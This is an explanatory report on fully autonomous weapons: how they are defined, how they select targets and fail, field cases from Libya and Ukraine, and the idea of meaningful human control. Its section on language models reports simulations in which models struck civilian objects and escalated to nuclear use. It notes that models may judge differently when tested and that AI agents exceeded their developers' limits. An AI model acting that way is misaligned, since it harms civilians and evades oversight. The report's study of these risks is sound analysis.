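# Fully autonomous weapons and their possible use against a country's own people

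## What makes a weapon fully autonomous

An autonomous weapon is one that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It is fully autonomous when nobody approves or supervises the individual attacks. Land mines fit this description, so armed forces have had crude versions for a long time. Better sensors and artificial intelligence (AI) are widening the range of targets that such weapons can search for, and governments are investing in them as a result. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that on September 30, 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which will supply autonomous and robotic systems across the American military.

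Critics of these weapons have two separate worries. One is that a machine may kill the wrong person, because its software mistakes a farmer's truck for an army truck or an enemy fools its sensors. The other is that a machine may obey an order that people would refuse, such as an order to fire on a peaceful crowd. These worries call for different remedies. Better engineering should reduce mistakes, but it does nothing to stop a machine from obeying such an order. It could even make the second problem worse, because a weapon that reliably hits what its owner wants to hit is more useful to an owner with criminal aims.

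Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, raised both worries, though the one about obedience only faintly, when he explained why he refused to let the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense) use the company's models in fully autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the best current AI systems are not reliable enough for the task. He added that, without proper oversight, nobody can count on such weapons to show the critical judgment of trained professional troops. He did not say whether that judgment includes refusing an order, which matters a great deal if the weapons are used against a country's own people.

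### Where the person stands in an attack

Soldiers call the steps of an attack a kill chain. A drone sent to destroy air-defence radars first finds a possible target by picking up a radar signal. Software then identifies the source by comparing the signal with a target profile, the set of sensor features that the weapon treats as marking a target, and the drone tracks the source. The remaining steps are the decision to attack this particular object, the strike, and an assessment of the damage and of whether to strike again. Engineers have automated many of these steps individually, for instance in weapons that point out possible targets to an operator or time the shot. According to the think tank CNAS (2021), the US military eventually fielded weapons that combined autonomy across all the functions of an engagement.

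With a human in the loop, the chain stops at the decision until a person approves the attack. The machine may do everything before that point and may steer the strike afterward. With a human on the loop, the chain runs by itself while a person watches and can stop it. If that person hesitates or their radio fails, the attack goes ahead, whereas with a human in the loop it would not. With a human out of the loop, the last human act before the assessment is to set the target profile and search area and launch the weapon. A person may or may not take part in the assessment.

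Even in this last case, according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a human always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack, and humans answer for whether it is lawful. The ICRC, the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, therefore resists saying that the machine decides whom to kill. Its position seems right, but what the human decides has changed. A commander who launches a weapon against any radar of a certain type within fifty kilometres has chosen a description rather than a particular radar, such as the one on a certain hill, and what the weapon hits depends on what matches that description. ICRC (2026) therefore describes the user of an autonomous weapon as unable to determine in advance who or what it will strike, or exactly when or where.

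### Two definitions

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Meaningful Human Command* that no definition of a fully autonomous weapon is universally accepted, and they name the Pentagon's as the most cited. That definition appears in the glossary of the U.S. Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), available online as AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. It describes an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". To engage a target is to use force against it.

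The ICRC's definition also covers weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention after activation. It adds that sensors detect signs such as heat, shape, movement or a radar signature, and that the weapon strikes when the readings match a generalized target profile. Neither definition requires AI, so a weapon with a simple trigger can qualify. Even extensive use of machine learning doesn't make a weapon fully autonomous if a person picks every target.

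The ICRC and the Pentagon treat mines differently. The ICRC counts them as autonomous weapons, though unsophisticated ones. A mine would also seem to fit the Pentagon's wording, since it explodes without further intervention by an operator, but the directive excludes mines from its scope, along with cyber capabilities and unarmed platforms. The Pentagon's policy expressly covers weapons that apply non-lethal or non-kinetic force (force that does not work by physical impact, such as jamming), whereas the ICRC refers simply to force.

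The Pentagon also uses finer categories, which the ICRC does not. Its subcategory of operator-supervised autonomous weapons covers those that let a person step in and end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable, which roughly corresponds to a human on the loop. The next level down is semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected, roughly corresponding to a human in the loop. The ICRC observes that a human supervises almost all existing autonomous weapons in real time, but both it and the Pentagon still count these supervised weapons as autonomous.

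It is not always clear whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous. Under the Pentagon's glossary, the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a "specific target group", such as one formation of enemy tanks, and leave the weapon to attack its members. A general class, such as every tank of a certain model, does not qualify. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an analysis on the law and security site Just Security, gives the example of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search the area for single tanks that may have belonged to the formation, it is doubtful whether the operator has selected the targets in any useful sense.

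Homing missiles raise a similar difficulty. The Pentagon treats a missile that finds its target only after launch as semi-autonomous if its users fire it so that its seeker will probably detect only the target they chose. The ICRC excludes weapons that merely lock on to a target someone has already defined, but it counts any other weapon as autonomous if a generalized target profile triggers the strike. Some missiles could therefore be semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition but autonomous under the ICRC's.

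Neither definition identifies the *fully* autonomous weapons discussed in public debate. Amodei uses the phrase for weapons that take humans "out of the loop entirely", which is close to how this report uses it. Other writers apply it to any weapon that meets the Pentagon's definition, including those with a supervisor standing by. So two people can agree on every fact about an army's equipment and still disagree about whether it already has fully autonomous weapons.

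The American wording may also change. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum instructing the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gives early September as the deadline. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has finished a new text.

### Four weapons on the scale

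Remotely piloted drones are at the end of the range with the most human control. A pilot watches through the drone's camera, picks the target and steers the strike from a distance, while the machine may do little more than keep itself level. The Straits Times reports that drones account for an estimated 70 per cent of Russian casualties in the war in Ukraine, but that figure does not measure autonomy, since "unmanned" means only that nobody is aboard. An aircraft with a pilot on the ground can still carry a weapon that selects its own targets, so the Pentagon's directive also covers autonomous functions on remotely operated armed platforms.

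The next case is the drone that guides itself over the last stretch of its flight. Radio jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot shortly before impact, and software can take over the steering once the pilot has marked a target. In Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, Ukraine used small quadcopters against airfields deep inside Russia. According to Just Security, operators still chose the final target groups on their screens, while each drone could correct its course after losing the signal, use onboard computer vision to identify and prioritize targets, and detonate on impact. The operator was in the loop when choosing the targets but out of it for the strike if the link then failed, because nobody could call the drone back. Most classifications depend on who makes the targeting decision, so these drones are semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. The ICRC also doesn't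 consider a weapon autonomous if its software only steers it toward a pre-defined target, though a drone that itself ranks targets within a group is closer to being autonomous.

A ship's automatic missile defence is autonomous under both definitions. A typical close-in system combines a radar with a rapid-firing gun. In automatic mode, it detects an incoming missile, tracks it and fires. Missiles may arrive too fast or in too great a number for a sailor to approve each shot, so the sailor supervises and can suspend the firing, an arrangement known as a human on the loop. This is the least controversial use of autonomy in weapons because the targets are missiles over open water, with few bystanders. According to the ICRC, militaries now mainly use autonomous weapons against military objects such as projectiles, radars and warships, usually where there are no civilians or where barriers keep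 them away. The ICRC also sees these limits eroding as militaries seek swarms, more types of target and more offensive uses.

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area, then dives into its target and explodes. The name describes how the weapon flies and gives little indication of who picks the target. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, could detect, attack and destroy radar transmitters by itself, and according to Just Security it arguably met the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. With nobody supervising each attack, it belongs at the fully autonomous end. Operators of earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600, by contrast, largely piloted it until the final dive. The Altius, made by the American company Anduril, can reportedly carry out a whole mission unaided, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the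 final decision on each target. Only a policy and a setting keep that decision with a human, and the weapon's owners could change both without building a new weapon.

Russia may have gone further with the V2U, a loitering munition it deployed in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous, and it can reportedly use AI to select and attack targets without an operator. The claim comes from one side in a war, so it calls for some caution. Just Security interprets existing US policy as authorizing no offensive fully autonomous weapons and knows of no reports to the contrary, but the Pentagon has not directly said that it has none in use.

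Decision-support systems recommend targets or actions to a person, who formally decides. The ICRC therefore leaves them out of its definition of autonomous weapons, and they do not belong on this scale. If a commander takes a list of targets from such a system and sends piloted aircraft to bomb them, no autonomous weapon has been used. But if the commander approved the list in a few seconds, it is fair to question whether they really decided anything. Definitions based only on the weapon do not cover the loss of human judgment that happens earlier, when the software draws up the list.

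### The report from Libya

The best-known claim that a fully autonomous weapon has already attacked people concerns Libya in 2020. A 2021 United Nations report to the Security Council described how Libyan government forces used the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, during the country's second civil war. According to Just Security, forces used the drones to identify and attack supply convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection between the operator and the munition. Some analysts concluded that the weapon had been fully autonomous. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this, saying that a human operator is meant to carry out the drone's precision strikes in full.

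According to a UN report, the drones were used in Libya and could attack without a data link. It is not established that they selected their own targets there, so the episode is best treated as a possible first case. The lack of a data link does not prove that they chose targets themselves, because the self-guiding drones in Ukraine also fly without one after a person has chosen the target. To establish what happened in Libya, one would need to know what the operators did before the connection ended and which mode they had set the drones to. The manufacturer's denial is not enough to settle the question, because STM has an obvious interest in the answer, and its account of how customers should use the weapon is not evidence of how Libyan forces used it.

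### Why use at home is different

Most of this vocabulary comes from people thinking about war. The Pentagon's directive binds only the Pentagon's own organizations, not police departments or border agencies, and the ICRC's 2025 paper expressly leaves out law enforcement and human rights law. But the definitions apply reasonably well to domestic use. A drone that picks people out of a crowd and fires rubber bullets at them, with no operator choosing whom, is selecting and engaging targets whether the military or the police own it.

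A navy can point an autonomous gun at the open sea and be fairly confident that anything approaching at the speed of a missile is a missile. In a city at home, however, the targets are residents, who have legal rights against the state that is using force on them. In most legal systems, these include a right not to be killed merely for belonging to a hostile group, and sensors cannot detect whether someone has forfeited that right.

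The force also answers to the government that those residents may be opposing. In a war between states, each side's army stands between its own people and the enemy's weapons. At home, the same government may choose the targets, own the machines and run the inquiry afterwards, and the people most likely to stop an unlawful attack are the ones it has ordered to carry it out. The position of the human in the loop therefore matters for more than accuracy, because it determines when an operator can refuse. The pilot of a remote drone can refuse each shot. A supervisor on the loop can still prevent an attack, but only by acting in time. Once the human is out of the loop, only the operator who launches the weapon can refuse, perhaps before anyone knows who will be in the street.

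## How an autonomous weapon picks its targets, and how it fails

Suppose an army sends a small attack drone to look for supply trucks along a road. Its camera produces thirty or more images a second, each a grid of numbers that record brightness and colour. A neural network, a program that engineers have tuned on many labelled example images, draws a box around each region that resembles the examples. It scores each box for every category, such as truck, tank or person, and links the boxes from one image to the next so that a moving truck counts as one object. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, divides this work into detection, classification and tracking.

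The software also has to compare each object with the target profile. ZIR, a Ukrainian add-on kit for strike drones, can recognize and lock on to infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery and tanks, among other things, from a kilometre away. For a fully autonomous weapon, somebody has to specify which of the categories it recognizes are targets and how high the score must be for it to attack. If the profile is "truck, at least 0.90", the weapon attacks an object that scores 0.93 as a truck but not one that scores 0.88. The score can be read as a probability only if engineers have calibrated it by checking that nine out of ten objects scoring 0.9 are trucks.

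In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, the military analyst Oleksii Hetman explains that a drone's computer compares the camera image with examples loaded beforehand and steers toward a match, without understanding the situation as an operator would. This process does not establish what a truck is doing on the road.

### What people decide before the launch

A designer chooses the training images, the categories and usually the default threshold. A commander chooses the search area, the time and the kinds of object to attack. Even a drone that selects its own target depends on this kind of preparation. Amir (2026) reports in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that a Swedish drone selected its target using a map that a human had drawn.

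In July 2026, a small Russian drone exploded at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in southern Ukraine, and killed a 19-year-old student and two other civilians. According to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*, investigators concluded that people had sent the drone to the general area and its software had then selected the exact target, most likely propane tanks of a kind covered in its training. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* calls these the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting.

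The evidence is better than in the Libyan case, though it too comes from one side in a war. The wreckage had no communication antennas, which suggests only that nobody was steering the drone at the end. But it also contained an Nvidia computer and, as Katola (2026) reports in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, object-recognition software that the investigators could read. If the investigators are right about the propane tanks, the software may have worked as intended. In that case, a better camera would not have prevented the deaths, because the fault lay with whoever sent a weapon with that target profile to a petrol station in a city.

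### Why rare targets bring false alarms

Even accurate software can flag mostly the wrong people when real targets are rare. Suppose a weapon searches a town of 10,000 people, 50 of whom are fighters, and its software flags 95 per cent of the fighters and only 2 per cent of everyone else. That is about 47 fighters and 199 other people. If the weapon attacked everyone flagged, it would hit about four bystanders for each fighter.

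In general, if *p* is the share of fighters in the population, *s* the share of fighters that the software flags and *f* the share of other people that it flags, the share of flags that are correct is *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). The result depends heavily on *p*, which varies from place to place even if the software stays the same. If half of the 10,000 people were fighters, the same software would flag 4,750 fighters and 100 others, and 98 per cent of its flags would be correct. An army therefore can't assume that an accuracy figure from the front line will hold in a city at home, where very few people in a crowd may be armed.

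A stricter threshold flags fewer bystanders but misses more fighters. Suppose it cuts the false alarms from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent but also lowers the share of fighters flagged from 95 to 70 per cent. The software now flags 35 fighters and about 20 other people, so nearly two in three flags are right, but it misses 15 fighters instead of two or three. For about 95 per cent of its flags to be correct while it still catches 35 fighters, it could flag only two of the 9,950 other people. Whoever sets the threshold decides how many bystanders to endanger for each fighter. A person who checks every flag could remove some of the errors, though human reviewers miss errors too.

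Published error rates are easy to misread for the same reason. CSIS gives a false-positive rate of 1.6 per cent for Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that recognizes drones and missiles by their sound. If this means that 1.6 per cent of alarms are false, air-defence crews can trust nearly every alarm. If it means that 1.6 per cent of harmless sounds set off an alarm, a station surrounded by cars and birds might produce more false alarms than true ones.

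### How recognition fails

Engineers can tune a network only on the images they have, and the battlefield may soon look different. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes shifts in the input, such as a change in brightness or contrast, from shifts in the labels. Snow on a truck changes the input, whereas if civilians start to drive old army trucks, the images stay the same but the right answer changes. A team at Ukraine's defence ministry had such a problem in 2022 with software it trained on roadside camera footage to follow Russian columns. CSIS reports that the models became less useful after the Russians withdrew from the north, and that the team had to work with drone footage, in which vehicles appear at other angles and sizes.

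*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026), a paper on self-driving cars, describes a detector whose makers set its thresholds on familiar images and then ran it on unfamiliar ones, where it erred mostly by missing objects. In another experiment, recalibration improved the scores in fog, but the software still located objects less accurately than in clear weather. Thresholds that engineers set once on familiar data therefore do not guarantee a particular miss rate on other data. A weapon that fails to detect a truck may only waste a flight, but failing to detect a child beside the truck is much worse if the weapon is supposed to hold its fire when people are near.

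An enemy can also cause errors on purpose. Both armies in Ukraine set out inflatable tanks and fake artillery, which confuse software and human operators. CSIS says AI also helps expose decoys and camouflage, but the advantage lasts only while engineers keep retraining the software on recent footage. An army that captures a drone with readable software, like the one in Zaporizhzhia, may be able to work out what triggers it. Decoys mostly waste ammunition, but disguising military vehicles as civilian ones is more dangerous to bystanders, because the attacker may respond by adding civilian vehicles to the target profile.

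Wounded and surrendering soldiers pose a harder problem. The laws of war protect a soldier who has given up or can no longer fight, but his uniform, shape and body heat may hardly change. Designers could train software to recognize raised hands or a white flag. However, a wounded man lying still can look much like a sniper, and fighters would soon fake any signal that reliably stopped the weapon. In 2026, Ukraine's president announced that Russian soldiers had surrendered to a force of drones and ground robots with no infantry present. But people remotely controlled the robots in a comparable operation in December 2024, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026). A remote operator can understand an improvised gesture of surrender, which an autonomous weapon would miss unless its target profile already provided for it.

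Jamming, which drowns a radio signal in noise, can suddenly prevent a human on the loop from intervening, though it does not damage the recognition software. It can also block satellite positioning, so that the drone applies a sound target profile in the wrong place. To navigate without satellite positioning, Ukrainian drones compare the roads and rivers below them with stored satellite images, according to Euromaidan Press (2026). A specialist warned UNN that an error on a 200-kilometre autonomous flight could still make the drone a threat to civilians or friendly forces.

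Copies of the same software also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose ten soldiers judge independently, and each has a 2 per cent chance of mistaking a certain farm truck for an army truck. The chance that all ten are wrong is 0.02 to the tenth power, which is practically zero. If ten drones run the same network and film the truck from similar angles, the chance that all ten are wrong may be close to 2 per cent. The average number of mistakes is the same, but the drones make them at the same time, so a second drone is no check on the first. (Soldiers are not fully independent either, since they share rumours and bad intelligence.) Swarms whose members communicate and adapt together were still at the stage of small experiments when CSIS did its research, but the same error can occur in many drones even if they don't communicate. DroneXL (2026) reports that Ukrainian factories fit tens of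 thousands of drones a month with guidance modules from a single company, The Fourth Law.

### What the Ukrainian hit rates measure

Ukraine has the most experience with automated guidance. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that large-scale use began in 2025 on short-range quadcopters and in 2026 on fixed-wing drones that attack supply routes farther back. Ukraine adopted it mainly because ordinary first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies through the drone's camera, had become unreliable under jamming.

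VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* describes a drone strike on a warehouse near the border village of Borysivka that Russian drone operators appeared to be using. Two pilots had already failed to hit it with ordinary drones because of jamming. A third flew a Bumblebee, a quadcopter that can finish an attack on its own. His navigator confirmed the target by checking the camera image against a digital map, and the pilot flipped a switch to hand control to the drone. The drone lost contact near the ground but still hit the wall.

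The best-known hit rates come from CSIS, which reports that guidance of this kind raises the share of strikes that succeed from around 10 to 20 per cent to around 70 to 80 per cent. Success means landing within a "reasonable radius" of the target, not on a chosen point. CSIS also reports that highly skilled pilots typically succeed 30 to 50 per cent of the time without such guidance, so their gain is probably closer to a doubling. CSIS based its study on interviews with military officials and manufacturers, not on a controlled trial.

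The evidence for other figures is weaker still. Defence Matters reports a company claim that The Fourth Law's module brings two to four times as many hits for about 10 per cent more money, but adds that nobody has published independent test data. RBC-Ukraine, citing Le Monde, says the first ten test launches with the module all hit their targets. This result is encouraging, but a weapon that hits 75 per cent of the time would also hit all ten targets in about one in eighteen sets of ten launches.

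The largest count comes from Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces. According to UNIAN's *Unmanned Systems Forces Set a Record* (2026), he announced that his units had struck 188,145 targets in 435,700 strike missions between September and November 2026, or about 43 targets per 100 missions. He says the military's Delta information system confirms the data. But he did not separate drones with automated guidance from those without it, so the count doesn't measure how much the guidance contributed.

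These numbers measure whether drones hit their targets but not whether those targets were lawful, which matters most once software selects them. A pilot told Reuters that without AI guidance he could never have hit what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away. If it had been a tractor, the guidance would have worked equally well and the strike could still have been recorded as a hit.

How much the pilot still does varies from weapon to weapon. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) found that drones with machine learning still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying the target and adapting the software to new surroundings. The Hornet, a loitering munition that Ukraine uses against supply vehicles, needs less help. Ukrainian forces can launch hundreds toward a rough area more than 100 miles away and let the AI direct them onto targets they find, an analyst says in Teslova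 (2026). A defence source told Janes (2026) that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, and that most of the strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting. It is unclear how often an operator confirmed the target.

CSIS found no full autonomy on the battlefield in evidence running to about the end of 2024, but one developer's account contradicts this. In *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник*, Сизов (2026) reports the developer's description of an experiment near Bakhmut about two years earlier. The developer says the drones lost contact with their operators on entering an area, then searched for targets and attacked on their own. The developers say destroyed vehicles and dead Russian soldiers were found there afterwards, but this doesn't show what else the drones attacked. Ukraine has not adopted the method widely.

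### What a language model would add

The programs that guide these drones are small and specialized. A general-purpose language model, the kind behind chatbots, could work at a higher level by turning an order into a plan, dividing the tasks among several drones and changing the plan when something goes wrong. Researchers have tried this with unarmed drones in simulation. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) turns one plain-language instruction into a reconnaissance mission for several drones. The drones located the incident they were looking for in 95.7 per cent of 255 simulated missions. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) connected 22 models to simulated drones and found that most, but not all, missions succeeded.

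Reliability also depends on matching the model to the job. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (2026) tested ten models, each flying a single simulated drone on four types of task. Each task had 20 episodes, and each model flew every episode twice. One model did best at reaching fixed targets, another at tracking, and a third at combined searching and tracking. An army that picked a model for its average score could choose the wrong one for a particular mission.

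Testers can measure how well a system finds an object more easily than how well it judges whether to attack it. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 act for nations in 90 crisis simulations across three regions. All three models selected civilian objects as targets, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 per cent. LLaMA 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. The models also tolerated more harm as a crisis went on, with an average score for simulated civilian casualties rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Drinkall tested ordinary commercial models and does not claim to predict how versions adapted for military use would behave.

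In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) cast three newer models as the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides publicly declared an intention and privately chose an action from a list that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. A model deliberately chose all-out nuclear war only once, but no model chose any of the eight options that made a concession, even when it was losing.

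Time pressure seemed to make GPT-5.2 much more likely to use nuclear weapons. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. Still, an army that tested a model only without deadlines could badly misjudge how the model would behave in a crisis.

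It is hard to say how far these results apply to real operations, because ordering a nuclear strike in a text game is very different from assigning drones to a road. Models may also behave differently when researchers are watching, as the title of *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) suggests. A high rate of escalation means more if people in the same position would have escalated less. Payne cites a comparison by Lamparth and colleagues, who found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. In several incidents outside such games in 2026, AI agents exceeded the limits their developers had set.

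### Whether machines would err less than soldiers

Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that the weapons should be compared with soldiers, who also make terrible mistakes. Soldiers panic, fire at imagined threats when exhausted and sometimes take revenge for dead friends, and software does none of this. Ukrainian officials who spoke to CSIS cited fatigue and stress as reasons to hand more of the work to machines. Because a drone has no life to protect, its designers can also make it risk destruction to fly closer and wait for a clearer view, whereas a frightened soldier might fire at once. A drone's recordings, if they survive, may also be better evidence than a soldier's memory.

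This argument is plausible, especially for errors caused by fear. But a commander who wants revenge can still set a low threshold or a broad target profile, and the machine will apply it automatically. The Ukrainian data don't yet support the argument either, because a drone can fly better than a tired pilot and still be no better at telling fighters from civilians. The same gap in the evidence is a reason for caution about the opposite claim, which some AI developers rely on, that the technology is still too unreliable.

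A good trial would show soldiers and the weapon's software the same scenes, with targets as rare as they are where the army plans to use the weapon. The scenes would include decoys, bad weather, and wounded and surrendering people, and outsiders would choose them after the manufacturer had fixed the threshold. Testers would compare how many wrongful attacks the soldiers and the software each made per thousand encounters with people or things that nobody should attack, and how many real targets each missed. The army could then run the software on unarmed drones in the field, record what it would have attacked, and send investigators to find out what was there.

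Such a trial would have to be large. If the software makes no mistakes in *n* independent encounters, the trial shows with 95 per cent confidence only that its error rate is below about 3/*n*. An army would thus need some 3,000 flawless encounters to claim fewer than one error in a thousand, and more if the conditions changed. The results would also depend on who decided what counted as an error. If the army that ordered an attack on a peaceful crowd made that decision, it would record a soldier's refusal to fire as a missed target.

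## What meaningful human control requires, and whether people can exercise it

Many governments and campaigners propose meaningful human control as the answer to two different problems: weapons that make mistakes and weapons that obey criminal orders. Under this standard, people must have enough knowledge, time and power over a weapon to decide on its use of force and answer for it. Hardly anyone argues against human control, but people disagree about how much an operator must know and do. It is also uncertain whether operators can exercise such control at all when the weapons are fast and numerous.

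### Where the phrase comes from

In March 2013 a British defence minister, Lord Astor, assured Parliament that the operation of weapons systems would "always be under human control". *Killer Robots* (2013), published a month later by the small British campaign group Article 36, welcomes the promise but points out that it might mean little. Somebody always sets some limits for a weapon's mission, so every weapon is already under human control if the phrase is read loosely enough.

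A 2011 doctrine note from the Ministry of Defence had given the group reason to worry. It described a drone that looks for a certain type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. According to the note, letting the drone fire on the basis of its own sensors would be "only a small technical step" and would be "entirely legal" if the system properly applied the laws of war. The minister's promise was compatible with this doctrine only if "control" meant very little. Article 36 therefore asked for *meaningful* human control, specifically over individual attacks.

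The idea reached the United Nations within weeks. Christof Heyns, a UN special rapporteur, told the Human Rights Council that people should keep "meaningful control over weapons of war" and asked states to pause development of autonomous weapons. According to International Business Times' *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group*, Britain was the only one of 26 countries to call existing law sufficient. That November the campaigners took the matter to members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Article 36 asked in its *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013) at what point human control over a weapon ceases to be meaningful. By 2014, according to Liu and Xu (2025) in *Human-controllable AI*, meaningful human control was a central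 theme of the talks.

UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noticed that people had started to use the phrase "meaningful human control" without the words "over individual attacks", so it could refer to control over a weapon system, over its critical functions or over each strike. An army that tests its drones, locks them in a depot and can recall them at any time controls the system well, even if nobody considers a particular strike before it happens. Hepworth and colleagues report that the UN expert group has since switched to the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

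### What the main accounts ask for

Article 36 made three demands in 2013. The operator and the people who plan the attack need information about the target area, why a particular object was identified as a target, the mission's aims, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects there. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. And the people who weigh the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome. Two years later, Article 36 (2015) added that control has to be more than a person pressing a button when a computer prompts them to. In the fullest version of its position, Article 36 asks that people make legal decisions and use "deliberative moral reasoning" for each attack.

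The group also had a reason for this besides accuracy. It argued that rules bind people who are free to break them, and that the law draws its force from people who keep choosing to comply. Nobody is likely to deploy a machine that could freely choose to break the law. The argument also implies that a machine that cannot choose to break a rule cannot choose to disobey an order, which matters if a government uses such weapons against its own people.

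In a 2015 primer for the think tank CNAS, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre based their account of meaningful human control on what soldiers already do. Gunners and pilots have long fired at targets they could not see, so a standard that required a person to watch every target would rule out much of ordinary warfare. Horowitz and Scharre named three components instead. The first is that operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons. The second is that they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their actions are lawful. The third, which puts much of the control in place before a war begins, is that engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and the army has trained its operators, so that they can control it effectively.

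The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control in 2018. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons, and what it does must trace back to at least one person who understands it and can properly take responsibility. Liu and Xu explain that the conditions adapt a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, a person is responsible for an act if it comes from a process that is the person's own and that would respond to good reasons to act otherwise. Suppose a drone is diving at an army truck and the driver climbs out with his hands up. If the drone keeps diving, it fails the first condition, even if an officer approved the strike a minute earlier. On this account, having a person in the loop does not guarantee control. The weak point of the first condition is the word "relevant".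 A drone that fires on protesters exactly when the interior minister wants them shot responds perfectly to the minister's reasons, so the account works only if somebody has already settled whose reasons count and which of them are morally acceptable.

In 2021 the ICRC called for limits on how armies use autonomous weapons, rather than describing what should go on in an operator's head. The limits cover the types of target and the area, duration and scale of the operation. The ICRC would confine the weapons to objects that are military by nature and to places without civilians, and it asks for supervisors who can step in and switch them off. Each limit makes the result easier to foresee. For example, a commander can predict what will be in one field for the next twenty minutes much better than what will be in a whole town tomorrow afternoon.

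### Two weapons compared

Put together, the accounts yield a set of questions that one can ask of any weapon:

- Did a person choose a particular object to attack, or only a description?
- What did that person know about the place, the people in it and the weapon's usual mistakes?
- How long did they have, and could they check the machine against anything except its own output?
- Could they stop the attack, and what does the weapon do if the radio link fails?
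- What types of target, what area, how many hours and how many strikes did they allow?
- Would the weapon hold its fire if the reason for the attack disappeared?
- Who answers for the result, and did they understand the weapon?

The first example is a warship whose crew expects a missile attack and switches its close-in gun to automatic. The crew has chosen only a description of the target, such as "small, fast and heading for the ship", but hardly anything harmless at sea fits it. The gun reaches a few kilometres, and the crew can suspend the firing or return to manual mode once the danger has passed. A missile at the speed of sound covers the last five kilometres in about fifteen seconds, so the crew's most important decision is whether to switch on automatic mode. Article 36 was cautious about these guns in 2013, but it recognized the argument that the operator understands what the sensors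 react to and controls where and for how long they work. It also accepted that one attack may include several target objects, which would cover a salvo of missiles. The gun can therefore be under meaningful human control, but it would not be if the crew left it on automatic for a month beside a busy air route.

Suppose that a commander sends 100 drones to search a town for armed fighters for a day and lets them attack whatever matches. The commander has again chosen a description, but this time thousands of people live among the possible targets. What the commander knew at dawn, when the streets were empty, is out of date by the time the market opens. A fighter may go home and put down his rifle, or a shopkeeper may pick one up to guard his shop, but the drones would detect only the rifle. If the radio link fails, nobody can call them back. The commander can still be held to account for launching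 them, but could not have said beforehand whom they would kill, or even roughly how many. Article 36 anticipated a case much like this, arguing that control stops being meaningful when a weapon makes several attacks that each require fresh thought about the target, the surroundings and the effects.

The commander would have much more control over the same drones if they were sent for twenty minutes against a row of guns in a field outside the town. Weapons therefore shouldn't be sorted into controllable and uncontrollable ones without asking what they are for. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) partly recognizes this, since it describes fully autonomous weapons as those that would select and engage targets *without* meaningful human control. The drawback of that definition is that nobody can tell whether a weapon is fully autonomous just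 by looking at it.

### How well people check a machine's advice

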